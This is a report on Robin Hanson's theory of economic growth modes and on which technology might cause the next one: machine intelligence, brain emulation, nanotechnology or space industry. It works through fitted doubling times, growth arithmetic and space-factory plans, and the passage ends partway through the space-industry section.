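# Which technology could drive the next growth mode: machine intelligence, brain emulation, molecular nanotechnology or space industry

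## What is a growth mode, and how fast might the next one be?

Gross world product is the total market value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, the global equivalent of a country's gross domestic product. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, it doubled between 2000 and 2019, to about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in purchasing power.

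A growth mode is a long period in which world output grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. This means that output doubles repeatedly over spans of about the same length, called the doubling time. The doubling time was about nine hundred years in the farming era and is fifteen to twenty years in the industrial era.

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has argued since 1998 that human history contains only a few growth modes, each far faster than the one before, and that another could begin this century. Some technology would presumably have to make it possible, and people who take the idea seriously disagree about which. The candidates considered in this report are machine intelligence built from scratch, computer emulation of human brains, molecular nanotechnology and space industry.

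### Three modes in two million years

Nobody measured world output before the last century or two. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) therefore uses estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long derived from population. Before industry, extra output mostly supported more people while consumption per head stayed near subsistence, so population roughly tracked output. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones, based partly on genetic evidence, which suggest there were about ten thousand humans two million years ago. This gave him 54 data points for all of human history.

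He first tried adding exponentials together, one per mode. The sum needed four terms to fit well, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no era that anyone would recognise. It seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. So he combined the modes with a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution form:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

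Here x and y are the contributions of an older and a newer mode, and a sets how abruptly the newer one takes over. With a = 1 the formula is a plain sum. A very large a makes the switch instant, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The best fit gave a = 2.4 for farming, a sharp change, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. It gave a = 0.094 for industry, a very gradual change. Three modes were now enough to fit the data, with an average error of 1.7 percent.

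| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years | 0.0003% | – |
| Farming | about 909 years | 0.08% | about 250 times |
| Industry, as observed | about 15 years | 4.7% | about 60 times |
| Industry, as the fitted underlying rate | 6.3 years | 11.6% | about 145 times |

Hanson's two figures for industry differ because his model treats the industrial revolution as unfinished. The fitted transition is so gradual that the new mode's contribution overtakes the old one's only around 2020, and growth should keep accelerating until output doubles every 6.3 years. Fifteen years is the doubling time he observed partway through. Since then, growth has, if anything, slowed. Output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, and a speaker on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) put the recent figure at 20 to 25 years. The most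 striking forecasts start from the 6.3-year figure, but it is a parameter of a fitted curve, and no one has yet seen the world economy grow that fast.

A growth mode is much bigger than an important invention. Writing, printing presses, steam engines and electricity all added to growth, but Hanson counts each of them as part of some mode, not as the start of one. He pictures a new mode as a small sector of the old economy that already grows at its own fast rate and eventually becomes so large that it sets the growth rate of the whole economy. His tentative example is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Most fast-growing activities never get that far because the size of the surrounding economy eventually limits them.

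### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson guesses the speed of the next growth mode by assuming that the growth rate will rise by about the same factor as it did at one of the earlier transitions. In his preferred model, the doubling time fell by a factor of between 150 and 240 at each of three transitions. One of these compares human hunters with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, so it is not a change from one economy to another. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by the three factors gave him doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

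He has published other ranges.

- In June 1998 Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short announcement of the first results, gave between one month and four years.
- In 2004 he gave 7 to 16 days, and expected the new mode within about seventy years. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, reposted that essay to a mailing list. The range follows from speed-ups of 150 to 300 times.
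- In 2008 he gave a week to a month, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, from speed-ups of 60 to 250 times.

Hanson's 2008 range of roughly a week to a month depends on starting from the fitted doubling time of six years. In the same piece, he wrote that the economy now doubles in about 15 years. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. Using only the observed rate would therefore lengthen all of these forecasts by a factor of two or more.

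The choice of model matters even more. The plain sum of four exponentials, applied to the same data in the same paper, gave possible doubling times of 0.05 years (under three weeks), 0.1 years, 1 year and 4 years. Hanson called the estimate from his preferred model "remarkably precise", but in the abstract of his December 2000 version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days.

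The dates of growth modes are less certain than their speeds. As a check, Hanson refitted his preferred model using only the data up to 1900. The refitted model gave almost the same underlying doubling time for industry, 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but put the transition to industry around 2060, forty years later than the full data did. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the longer run of brain growth for the comparison gives a date of about 2072.

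The 2004 essay also sketches what people would notice during the change if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution. World growth is 6 percent in 2040, which already assumes some acceleration from today. It reaches 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. The years are placeholders, but Hanson wanted to show that the change could go from barely distinguishable from noise to overwhelming everything else in about five years.

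All of this rests on two transitions between human economies, or three if animal brains are included. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is sympathetic to the exercise but calls the result merely a best guess. Others fit the same history with continuous acceleration instead of separate modes. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the growth rate rises by nearly half each time output doubles. Extended forward, that curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, and the curve in the earlier *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) does so around 2052. Both sides take these dates as a sign of drastic change or of a limit, not as literal forecasts.

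### What the doubling times mean as growth rates

Doubling times are easier to compare when converted to growth rates. If g is the continuous growth rate per year, the doubling time in years is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by g. The annual growth rate reported in newspapers is higher than g because growth compounds during the year. If output doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year.

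| Doubling time | Continuous rate g, per year | Output after one year | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.046 | 1.047 times | 4.7% |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 1.41 times | 41% |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 times | 100% |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 4,096 times | about 410,000% |
| 2 weeks | 18 | about 67 million times | about 6.7 billion % |

The rows are very unevenly spaced. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year, which multiplies its size by about 67 million. An economy that doubles once a year would need 26 years to grow as much. Economists who study the subject often use a threshold far below either rate. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which means a doubling time of about 2.6 years. Some readings of the historical pattern also predict growth near that rate. Freethink's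 *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) starts from the same stone, farming and industrial ages and predicts a fourth age with double-digit growth and doublings measured in years.

So a technology could fall far short of Hanson's two-week doubling time and still bring the fastest growth in history. Hanson points out that even at the slow end, a mode that doubled the economy every two years and lasted twenty doublings would be over in forty years, leaving the economy about a million times larger. He thinks growth would run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

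### Four candidates for the cause

The arithmetic above estimates how fast the next growth mode might be, but not which technology would cause it. Hanson concedes that economists remain fairly ignorant about what caused the earlier transitions, so history offers little help in identifying the next cause. He argues that only a cheap substitute for human labour could start a new growth mode, which favours machine intelligence and brain emulation over molecular nanotechnology and space industry. All four technologies have had advocates, though not all of these advocates were thinking about economic growth.

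**De novo machine intelligence** is artificial intelligence that people design or train without copying any particular brain. The British statistician I. J. Good made the original argument for a runaway process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this loop the intelligence explosion. His argument was about mach’s abilities, and a later argument about economic output does not need the loop. If machines can do nearly all the work that people do, the supply of workers can grow as fast as factories can make machines. By 2000 Hanson could cite the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to take over most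 human labour once a desktop machine matched the brain's raw computing power, in about the mid-2020s. He also cited formal models in which the economy then doubles in a year or much less.

**Brain emulation** means a computer model of one scanned brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The result is also called an upload or an em. Hanson (1994) made the early economic case in *If Uploads Come First*. Engineers would learn how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, respond to their inputs, then record every unit and connection in a particular brain and run the whole as software. He compares this to moving a program onto a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they know the language it is written in. Emulation could drive growth because uploads can be copied. A copied worker needs no childhood or schooling, so the population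 of uploads could increase as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, provided someone paid.

**Molecular nanotechnology** is the proposed manufacture of products by machines that place molecules under programmed control. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the calculation with which the engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in 1986. He imagined a device of a billion atoms that could copy itself by placing a million atoms per second, which would take a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. Because each copy would also make copies, the number of devices would double every 17 minutes. After ten hours and 36 doublings there would be over 68 billion devices, and in less than a day their total weight would reach a ton. The 17-minute doubling time is the shortest in any of the four proposals, but it describes a replicator in a bottle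 of ready-made chemicals, not an economy.

**Space industry** covers mining, energy production and manufacturing beyond Earth, but not launching satellites that serve customers on the ground. The best-known early version of the idea came from Gerard K. O'Neill, a physics professor at Princeton. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) argued that people could build self-sufficient habitats in space within two decades. Two years later, O'Neill (1976) described a colony of 10,000 people, possible by 1990, that would repay its cost by manufacturing solar power stations in orbit and supplying cheap energy to Earth. He began by disputing the orthodox belief that humanity was already close to its greatest possible size. That argument concerns how large an economy can become and leaves open how quickly it could reach that size.

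## What must a technology do to speed up the whole economy?

A technology can make the world much richer without starting a new growth mode. If it raises output once and growth then returns to its old rate, the result is only a level gain. In a new growth mode, output keeps doubling at a faster rate. Hanson proposed one test for such a technology in 1998 and another in 2004 that seems at first to contradict it.

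### The worst investment anyone still makes

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) treated growth as a matter of investment. He used "capital" for anything that helps make products people want, including a musician's skill as well as machines. Some capital is used to make things to consume, and some to make more capital. Growth depends on how much of their capital people devote to making more capital, and on how productive it is in that use.

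Investors fund the most profitable projects first, then less profitable ones, until they reach a project that barely pays enough to be worth the wait. That last project sets the market rate of return, which Hanson thinks depends largely on human nature. People prefer having things now to having them later, and he puts that preference at about 3 percent a year. If they expect to be richer later, they also want an extra return for saving, roughly equal to the growth rate of consumption per person, which was 2 percent in 1995. The market return was therefore about 5 percent. When technology improves, more projects earn at least the market return and people save more, but the market return itself hardly changes.

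Hanson argues that an invention does not necessarily raise growth by making the best projects enormously profitable, because investors compete away the extra profit by racing to start those projects first. Nobody holds a long-term right to colonise the Moon or to introduce a new kind of car, so somebody will start each project as soon as it promises an ordinary return, even if everyone would gain more by waiting. Microsoft's position in operating systems gave it very attractive investments, but that position had once been open to anyone, and its competitors tried harder because they could see what the winner would get.

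An invention could make a fair number of projects far more productive and still have no effect on growth if investors saw it coming. To push the economy into fast growth, it would have to greatly raise the return on the worst project that anyone still undertakes. That project could be in any industry or country, so the technology would have to improve almost every form of capital.

Speeding up the whole economy is hard because of bottlenecks, which are inputs that production cannot do without and that grow more slowly than the others. Aghion, Jones and Jones, economists who study AI and growth, describe what holds an economy back as whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Hanson uses electricity as an example. If generating it cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little in the short run, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it. In 1998, the cost of computers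 was falling very quickly, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the businesses that might use them was not. Hanson concluded that the world takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer, and that no single new technology was likely to produce very fast growth quickly.

He did leave another way open. In the simplest version of the model in his appendix, total growth is

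s(p − n)/(i − s)

where s is the share of income that people save, p is their impatience, n is population growth and i is the fraction of an investment's return that the investor keeps, the rest going to others, for instance to imitators. His figures for 1995 were s = 0.34, p = 0.03, n = 0.014 and i = 0.5, which give 3.4 percent a year. (The appendix labels this expression as growth per head, but the model's other equations make it total growth, of which 1.4 points were population.) As s approaches i, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and growth shoots up, provided that technology keeps supplying enough good projects. Hanson estimated that s had risen from 34 percent of i in 1825 to 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. On a straight line it would reach 100 percent in about 2150, through the combined effect of all new technologies.

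That date deserves little weight. Hanson chose the value of i "somewhat arbitrarily", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in a published commentary that the line had only three usable data points, which Hanson did not dispute. The paper's argument about breadth is more useful and doesn't depend on the date.

### What the world spends its money on

Six years later, in the 2004 essay that Finney reposted, Hanson argued that robots and artificial intelligence could speed up the whole economy after all. He found it hard to explain a new growth mode by space colonisation or new energy sources, because people now spend only a small part of their budgets on things like land and energy. But about 70 percent of world income pays for human labour, so anything that made labour much cheaper could have a huge effect.

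In the 2008 version, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each accounted for only a small percentage of economic activity in rich countries. Even radical nanotechnology, he wrote, would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10 percent of US output. Wages took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the rest paid for labour indirectly, since a company's profits partly reflect its founders' earlier efforts.

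The 2004 essay also makes an argument about the number of workers rather than their cost. Machines have mostly helped people do the jobs that machines cannot do, and so have raised wages. People have remained essential, and their numbers grow slowly, which has limited how fast the economy can grow. Machines that could do almost everything people do would remove that limit. A technology could in principle change the size of the wage bill without changing the slow growth of the workforce, or vice versa.

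### Finney's question

Hal Finney, who had commented on Hanson's work on growth modes, reposted the essay in October 2004. He quoted the 1998 conclusion that a single technology was unlikely to bring about very fast growth, and asked how Hanson reconciled it with the prediction that uploads or some other computer technology would cause such growth.

Hanson (1998) had more or less answered this question in *Singularity*, a mailing-list message of 27 September 1998 that gave his "best shot" at explaining how growth might jump. He wrote that how fast the labour population can grow now limits economic growth, and that uploads or AIs would remove that limit. Growth would then depend on how quickly labour became more productive, which might mean how quickly computer hardware improved. He thought it might be worth trying to put this into a standard growth model, and three days later he announced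 in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) that he had done so.

Judging by the dates, Hanson seems to have changed his mind, at least about emphasis. He dated the sceptical paper 30 March 1998 and announced the model exactly six months later. In between he had fitted his curves to the history of world output, and he told the mailing list that this historical trend was the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity. By March 2000 he was circulating a revised draft under the heading *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), and said that he basically predicted a singularity in the next century. He had already explored the idea of copied workers in his 1994 essay on uploads, but the sceptical paper never discusses uploads.

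The two positions are logically fairly compatible. To pass the 1998 test, a technology must improve almost every investment, and almost every investment uses labour. A cheap substitute for workers would help the worst project as well as the best. It would also remove Hanson's example of a bottleneck, the slow training of professionals, because one could copy a trained machine.

The worry about absorption is harder to answer. Hanson's 1998 list of inputs also includes land, raw materials, energy, places to put waste, legal adjudication and regulatory approval. Some of these consist largely of people's work, so cheaper labour would help with them. A court could hear more cases if it had more clerks, but it might still have to wait for a human judge. More workers would not create more land. Whether a substitute for labour meets the 1998 test therefore depends on how heavily production relies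 on inputs that labour cannot make.

### Three calculations

Some arithmetic helps to separate the level gains from the growth modes. The cases below use standard textbook formulas with round numbers.

Suppose a sector accounts for 10 percent of the economy's costs and a new technology brings its costs to zero. The workers and machines it used can move to the other 90 percent. If people need the sector's product in fixed proportion to everything else, total output rises by about 11 percent (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11).

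They may be able to use more of the free product in place of other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when proportions are fixed and 1 when each input keeps a constant share of spending whatever happens to its price. For an elasticity σ below 1, output rises by a factor of

(1 − share)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, this is 1/0.81, a gain of about 23 percent. At the world economy's average growth rate from 2000 to 2019, a gain of 11 percent is about three years' growth and 23 percent is about six. Growth then returns to its old rate because the other 90 percent has not changed.

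The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.9, the same sector would make output nearly three times larger. At 1, a free input could raise output without limit, although a thousandfold fall in its cost would only double output. So the elimination argument depends on both small spending shares and the assumption that people cannot easily use the cheap product in place of everything else. That assumption is reasonable for electricity or steel today, but a radical technology might change what people can do with its product.

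The gains calculated above are in real output, so they already include the benefit of lower prices. In 1999 a reader, Billy Brown, objected that molecular manufacturing could cut the price of a car to a few pennies while measured growth stayed modest. Hanson replied that published statistics leave out many benefits but would hardly leave out that one, and that he and Brown really disagreed about how fast prices would fall. Brown came to agree with him.

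**All capital becomes ten times cheaper, but workers stay scarce.** This scenario is far more generous than Hanson's description of nanotechnology because it makes every machine, building and road cheap. If capital receives one-third of income and labour two-thirds, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour.

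If the same savings buy ten times as much capital, output at first rises by a factor of the cube root of ten, or about 2.15. The richer economy then saves more and buys more capital, which raises output again. Each round's exponent is a third of the previous one, and the series 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 and so on sums to 1/2, so output ends up √10, or about 3.2, times its original level. This gain is worth more than thirty years of ordinary growth, but it amounts to fewer than two doublings. Growth then returns to its earlier rate because additional machines add less and less to each worker's output. If machines and workers are harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited capital would raise output by only half.

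Suppose the cost of all capital halved every two years, as the cost of computing has done. Under the original assumptions, this would add about 17 percentage points to the annual growth rate for as long as it continued. That alone would double output every four years, which would count as a growth mode. A technology that leaves human workers essential could therefore start a growth mode by continuously lowering the cost of nearly all capital, although not one in which output doubles every month. The elimination argument does not account for this possibility.

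**Factories can make the workers.** With ten times as many workers and the same capital, output would rise to about 4.6 times its original level, and it would approach ten times as capital caught up. This is a bigger gain than cheap capital gives, because labour's share of income is bigger, but it is still a one-time gain. To start a growth mode, the workforce has to keep growing as fast as everything else.

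In an economy where that is possible, and where people can manufacture every other necessary input too, nothing is left to run short. Economists call this an AK economy. Output is A × K, where A is the yearly output of one unit of capital. If people put a share s of output into new capital, and a fraction d of the existing capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

g = sA − d

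No term in this formula shrinks as capital accumulates, so growth doesn't slow down. For the world in 1995, Hanson (1998) put A at 0.15, s at 0.56 and d at 0.05, counting human skills as capital. These values give the same 3.4 percent as before.

For output to double every month, g has to be 8.3 per year. If people reinvested everything and nothing wore out, A would also have to be 8.3, so a unit of capital would have to produce its own value in about 44 days. Any consumption would raise the required A.

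| Doubling time | Payback needed if all output goes into new capital | Payback needed if half does |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 22 years | 11 years |
| 1 year | 17 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 20 days | 10 days |

These figures ignore wear. At Hanson's 1995 rates of saving and wear, a monthly doubling would need A to be about 15, a hundred times higher than his estimate. Automation alone wouldn't necessarily come close. If a fully automated economy had capital worth three years of its output, A would be one-third. With 5 percent of capital wearing out each year, the economy would double in about two and a half years if its owners reinvested everything, and in about six if they reinvested half. Either would be the fastest growth in history, but still far slower than a monthly doubling. That would require both machines that can replace workers and capital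 that produces output equal to its own value within weeks.

The formula also assumes that no input stays scarce. Suppose land receives 5 percent of income, its supply is fixed, and producers can substitute other inputs for it with an elasticity of 1. Growth would slow as capital accumulated, but output per unit of capital would fall by half only after capital had doubled twenty times, about a millionfold increase. If production needed land in fixed proportion, growth would stop as soon as the spare land ran out. An input's small share of current spending is therefore not enough to predict whether a shortage of it would slow growth slightly or stop it.

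Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses more cautious assumptions than the AK formula. In the simplest version of its model, doubling labour, computers and all other capital together raises output only about 1.7 times, so growth has to come from steady improvements in technology. With computer prices halving every two years, and other values that Hanson considered conservative, growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year when machines can replace workers, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If people still insist on human workers for some services, so that a fifth of labour's original weight in production stays with humans, the doubling time falls only to 27 months. These services slow growth only mildly because the model uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between types of work. With a lower elasticity, the remaining human jobs would limit growth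 much more.

### Labour from factories

Hanson's blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues that the economy could grow much faster if factories could make substitutes for almost all workers. Factories can already double physical capital in somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. But capital is of little use without workers, who take far longer to raise, so the economy has to grow mainly through innovation. Factory-made substitutes would remove this limit. Hanson thinks the resulting AK economy, in which output is proportional to capital, could plausibly double every month or so.

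Most of the post warns against assuming, as he thinks others do, that a given feedback loop will start a new growth mode. A new mode probably begins when a feedback loop, in which more of one thing leads to more of another and back again, is freed from whatever was limiting it. But such loops are very easy to think up. Denser cities produce more innovation, and some innovations allow taller buildings and so denser cities. Better tutorial videos teach people skills, including how to make better tutorial videos. If thousands of factors affect growth, there are millions of possible loops between them, but history contains perhaps five jumps to a much faster growth rate, so nearly all loops have never caused one.

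He aims this mainly at the intelligence explosion, which he considers one loop among thousands. He thinks its supporters need strong additional reasons for singling it out. He also thinks the labour loop would come first if an intelligence explosion can't start until machines are at least as smart as people.

The same warning applies to labour from factories. But Hanson can name what limits this loop today, the slow growth of the workforce, and a standard growth model shows what happens when that limit disappears. At the end of the 1998 paper, he asked anyone proposing a growth-changing technology to explain in ordinary economic terms why it would meet the conditions. His case for labour is that kind of explanation, which gives it a better claim than tutorial videos.

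The post doesn't establish the speed. It gives no source for its range of a few weeks to a few months, and the range depends heavily on what one counts. A factory might ship goods worth as much as itself in six weeks, but it makes them from steel, parts and electricity bought from others. If those purchases made up 80 percent of the goods' value, the factory would need thirty weeks to add value equal to its own cost. The economy as a whole also has to reproduce the steelworks and the power stations. In his 2008 article, Hanson made the more modest claim that being able to make machine workers as needed could "easily double or quadruple growth rates", which by itself would mean a doubling time of about four to eight years. He expected the rest of the speedup to come from cheaper computing and faster innovation. Measured estimates of how fast a whole economy could copy itself are a better guide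 than the output of a single factory.

### Would the test have found the Industrial Revolution?

A forecaster in 1760s Britain who looked for the next growth mode by Hanson's method of elimination would have ruled out cotton spinning, coal mining and steam power, because each was a small part of the economy. By the first calculation above, making an industry with 1 percent of total costs completely free would have given a gain of 1 percent, or 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. The forecaster would have looked instead for something related to food and farm work, where most of the money went.

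Science, which Hanson tentatively proposed as the cause of industrial growth, does even worse on this test. He suggested that the new mode came from specialists sharing knowledge through networks devoted to their subjects, but hardly anyone in 1750 spent money on scientific journals. If a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector, we should expect the next one to have a small share of spending at this stage, so a small share can't be a reason to rule a technology out.

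A small starting share delays a fast-growing sector's takeover of the economy but doesn't prevent it. Ten doublings are enough to take a sector from a thousandth the size of the surrounding economy to about the same size. Ignoring growth elsewhere, that takes 150 years at 15 years per doubling, or ten months at one month per doubling.

Defenders of the elimination argument can reasonably answer that cotton and steam didn't cause the last transition, since Hanson counts even steam engines as part of a growth mode and not as the start of one. If growth came from many improvements building on each other, no single industry's share of spending matters, and his 1998 doubt about single technologies looks well founded. But anyone who uses the argument to exclude candidates for the next transition should be able to explain what it would have included last time, which is hard when the cause of that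 transition is still unclear.

A better answer is to count spending on whatever a technology could replace, not on the technology itself. In the 1760s, people spent very little on steam engines but much more on the muscle power of people and animals. Likewise, thinking machines could replace labour, the largest item in the world's budget, even if the world spends very little on them today. This saves the argument about labour, but it also makes the rival technologies harder to exclude. Manufacturing's share of US output is no longer enough to dismiss nanotechnology, because one has to count everything that nanotechnology could replace. Bostrom made a similar point in his commentary on the 1998 paper. He expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to arrive close together, since each would quickly lead to the other, and thought the combination was easily broad enough to pass Hanson's test.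 Hanson agreed that both could have very wide uses, but doubted that early breakthroughs in either field would lead to more advanced ones so fast.

The strongest defence rests on what limits growth, not on spending shares. Most fast-growing activities never become growth modes because the size of the surrounding economy limits them. A sector that has to hire people from outside, as cotton mills hire spinners and solar panel factories hire engineers, can grow quickly only while it is small. To keep up its pace after that, it has to produce its own workers, or something that does their jobs, along with its own energy, materials and machines. Small markets today are therefore weak evidence against space industry and molecular nanotechnology. But an asteroid mine or a factory that places molecules one by one would still need somebody to design it, repair it and decide what it should make, and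 neither technology supplies workers or a substitute for them.

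## Could space industry do it?

When O'Neill began planning space colonies in the 1970s, he expected people to build them and their number to double every six years. Later engineers planned for machines to do most of the work and estimated doubling times between 90 days and two years. These doubling times are all projections, and each depends on what the planners assumed the colony or factory could import from Earth and who or what would do the work.

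### From colonies to workshops

In his 1974 article, O'Neill assumed that from about 2014 the workforce of each colony could build another colony in six years. At that rate, the number of colonies would grow two or three times as fast as the world economy, but far more slowly than if it doubled every month.

O'Neill wanted to avoid lifting most of a colony's mass from Earth. In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, O'Neill (1975) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that moving material from the Moon into free space takes only a twentieth as much energy as moving it from Earth. The Moon has no air, so an electric track several miles long, which he called a mass driver, could throw lunar soil straight into space. In six years it could launch 300 to 1,000 times its own mass. Rockets from Earth would bring only a few percent of the colony's mass, mainly the mass driver,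 a lunar outpost, a construction station, and the carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen that lunar soil lacks.

According to *A Survey of SPS 1976 PRC* (1976), a review of proposals for solar power satellites, the first colony would weigh about 500,000 tons and take six years to build, with 2,000 workers in space and about 200 on the Moon. Each worker in space would have to put up about 42 tons a year, which O'Neill compared to building large bridges. Of the 10,000 workers who then lived in the colony, 4,000 would build more colonies and 6,000 would build power stations. At the same rate, the 4,000 could finish a second colony in about three years, but filling it would take another 10,000 people, who would have to come from Earth or grow up in space. O'Neill thought machines would eventually do nearly all the construction, freeing people for landscaping and botany, but his schedule did not depend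 on it.

O'Neill (1980), in *Recent Work on Use of Lunar Materials for SPS Construction*, reported on workshops held to find the smallest useful operation. The resulting plan called for a mass driver and a small chemical plant on the Moon, another chemical plant in orbit, and a general-purpose machine shop at each site. The shops would be about 90 percent automated, with people on Earth directing many of the machines by radio and a small crew handling unusual breakdowns. They would make the simple, heavy, repetitive parts, while all electronics and precision parts would still come from Earth.

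The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a lunar installation that would weigh 37 tons and make 33 tons of finished products in 90 days. It could copy itself four times a year if Earth supplied the other four tons of each copy. An orbital plant would weigh 70 tons and need seven tons from Earth for each copy. Seven doublings, in less than two years, would bring the flow of lunar material to 300,000 tons a year. In the same review, O'Neill put the cost up to the first copy at well under $5 billion.

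If a tenth of each new installation has to come from Earth, imports double whenever the number of installations does. The seventh doubling would need 64 new copies of each plant, which means about 700 tons of parts from Earth in 90 days. O'Neill had budgeted 16 Space Shuttle flights for the first 447 tons of equipment and propellant. At the same load per flight, the parts alone would take 25 flights in three months, and the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. An operation like this can grow exponentially for a while, but after that it grows only as fast as Earth's factories and rockets can supply it.

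### NASA's self-copying factory

NASA had meanwhile become interested in factories that would need no such supplies. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1979 working group that considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. Starting with 100 tons of machinery, the job would take 6,000 years, or less than 20 if the machinery could copy itself. The following summer NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, pressed the participants in a study already under way in California to take the idea seriously, and four of them set up their own team to do so.

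*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Robots would dig up soil, chemical plants would separate it into elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble parts for a second factory. This is the original seed factory, a small automated plant that makes most of the parts for more plants like itself.

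The team assumed at the outset that the factory would weigh 100 tons and copy itself in a year. These often-repeated numbers were "strawman" values, meant to make the idea concrete. The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could foresee landing that much, about four Apollo payloads, and partly because some equipment would not work well at a smaller scale. It then estimated how much machinery would be needed to make 100 tons of products in a working year. The total came to between 63 and 146 tons, using between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power. The assumptions were therefore at least compatible with each other, but the team called its figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

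Each working year in the study's growth table takes two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines would stop during the lunar night. At that rate, the factory would double every two calendar years.

The study's most dramatic claim is that after 18 years the factories could produce over 4 billion tons a year, about as much as all human industry did at the time. These are again working years, and the claim also depends on a faster kind of growth. If each factory builds its own copy, the number of factories doubles every working year. If all the factories work together on each new one, it is finished and can help sooner, so the number multiplies by about 2.7 each working year. After 18 working years, or 36 calendar years, the study's table shows 3.7 billion tons with the faster growth and 13 million with the slower.

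Engineers call a system closed if it can make everything it is made of. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that 90 to 96 percent closure was achievable, with "vitamin parts" such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments still coming from Earth. Freitas and Gilbreath's team also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get the elements it needed. For 90 percent of the material, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product was enough. Full closure took 45 kilograms for the team's own design, which used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for a factory with the 84 elements in the estimate based on American industry. Because the last few percent required so much more soil, the team thought it might be better to import them.

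The ideal version needed no human labour on site or on Earth. The team also accepted designs that used remote control, computers that handled routine work under human supervision, or people who lived inside the factory and helped it reproduce. The team noted that economies run by people can also copy themselves, as Earth's already does. NASA's incoming leadership did not fund the plan.

### Starting with worse machines

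*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to land much less. The plan first appeared in an engineering journal in 2013. Instead of a factory that could copy itself, it would send 7.7 tons of good equipment to make a second generation of cruder machines from poor lunar alloys. Those machines would weigh two and a half times as much for the same output. Each later generation would improve on the last, roughly repeating industrial history since the 1700s, with engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge.

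After six generations and about 20 years, the lunar industry would make everything it needed. With the machines at half speed, a total of 12 tons would be landed from Earth, and the Moon would have 156 tons of equipment at the end. At full speed, 41 tons would be landed, and the Moon would have up to 40,000 tons of equipment.

At first, electronics would come ready-made from Earth. The Moon would supply 90 percent of them in the third generation, 95 percent in the fourth, 99 percent in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. In a version of the model without lunar chip-making, the mass to be launched from Earth grew exponentially, as it does in O'Neill's plan.

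People on Earth would operate the first robots remotely, despite a signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. The robots would gradually take over from them, and by the end would have abilities somewhere between those of a mouse and a monkey. The plan assumes, very ambitiously, that after a couple of decades of progress robots would build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Robots that could do this could also do most factory work on Earth.

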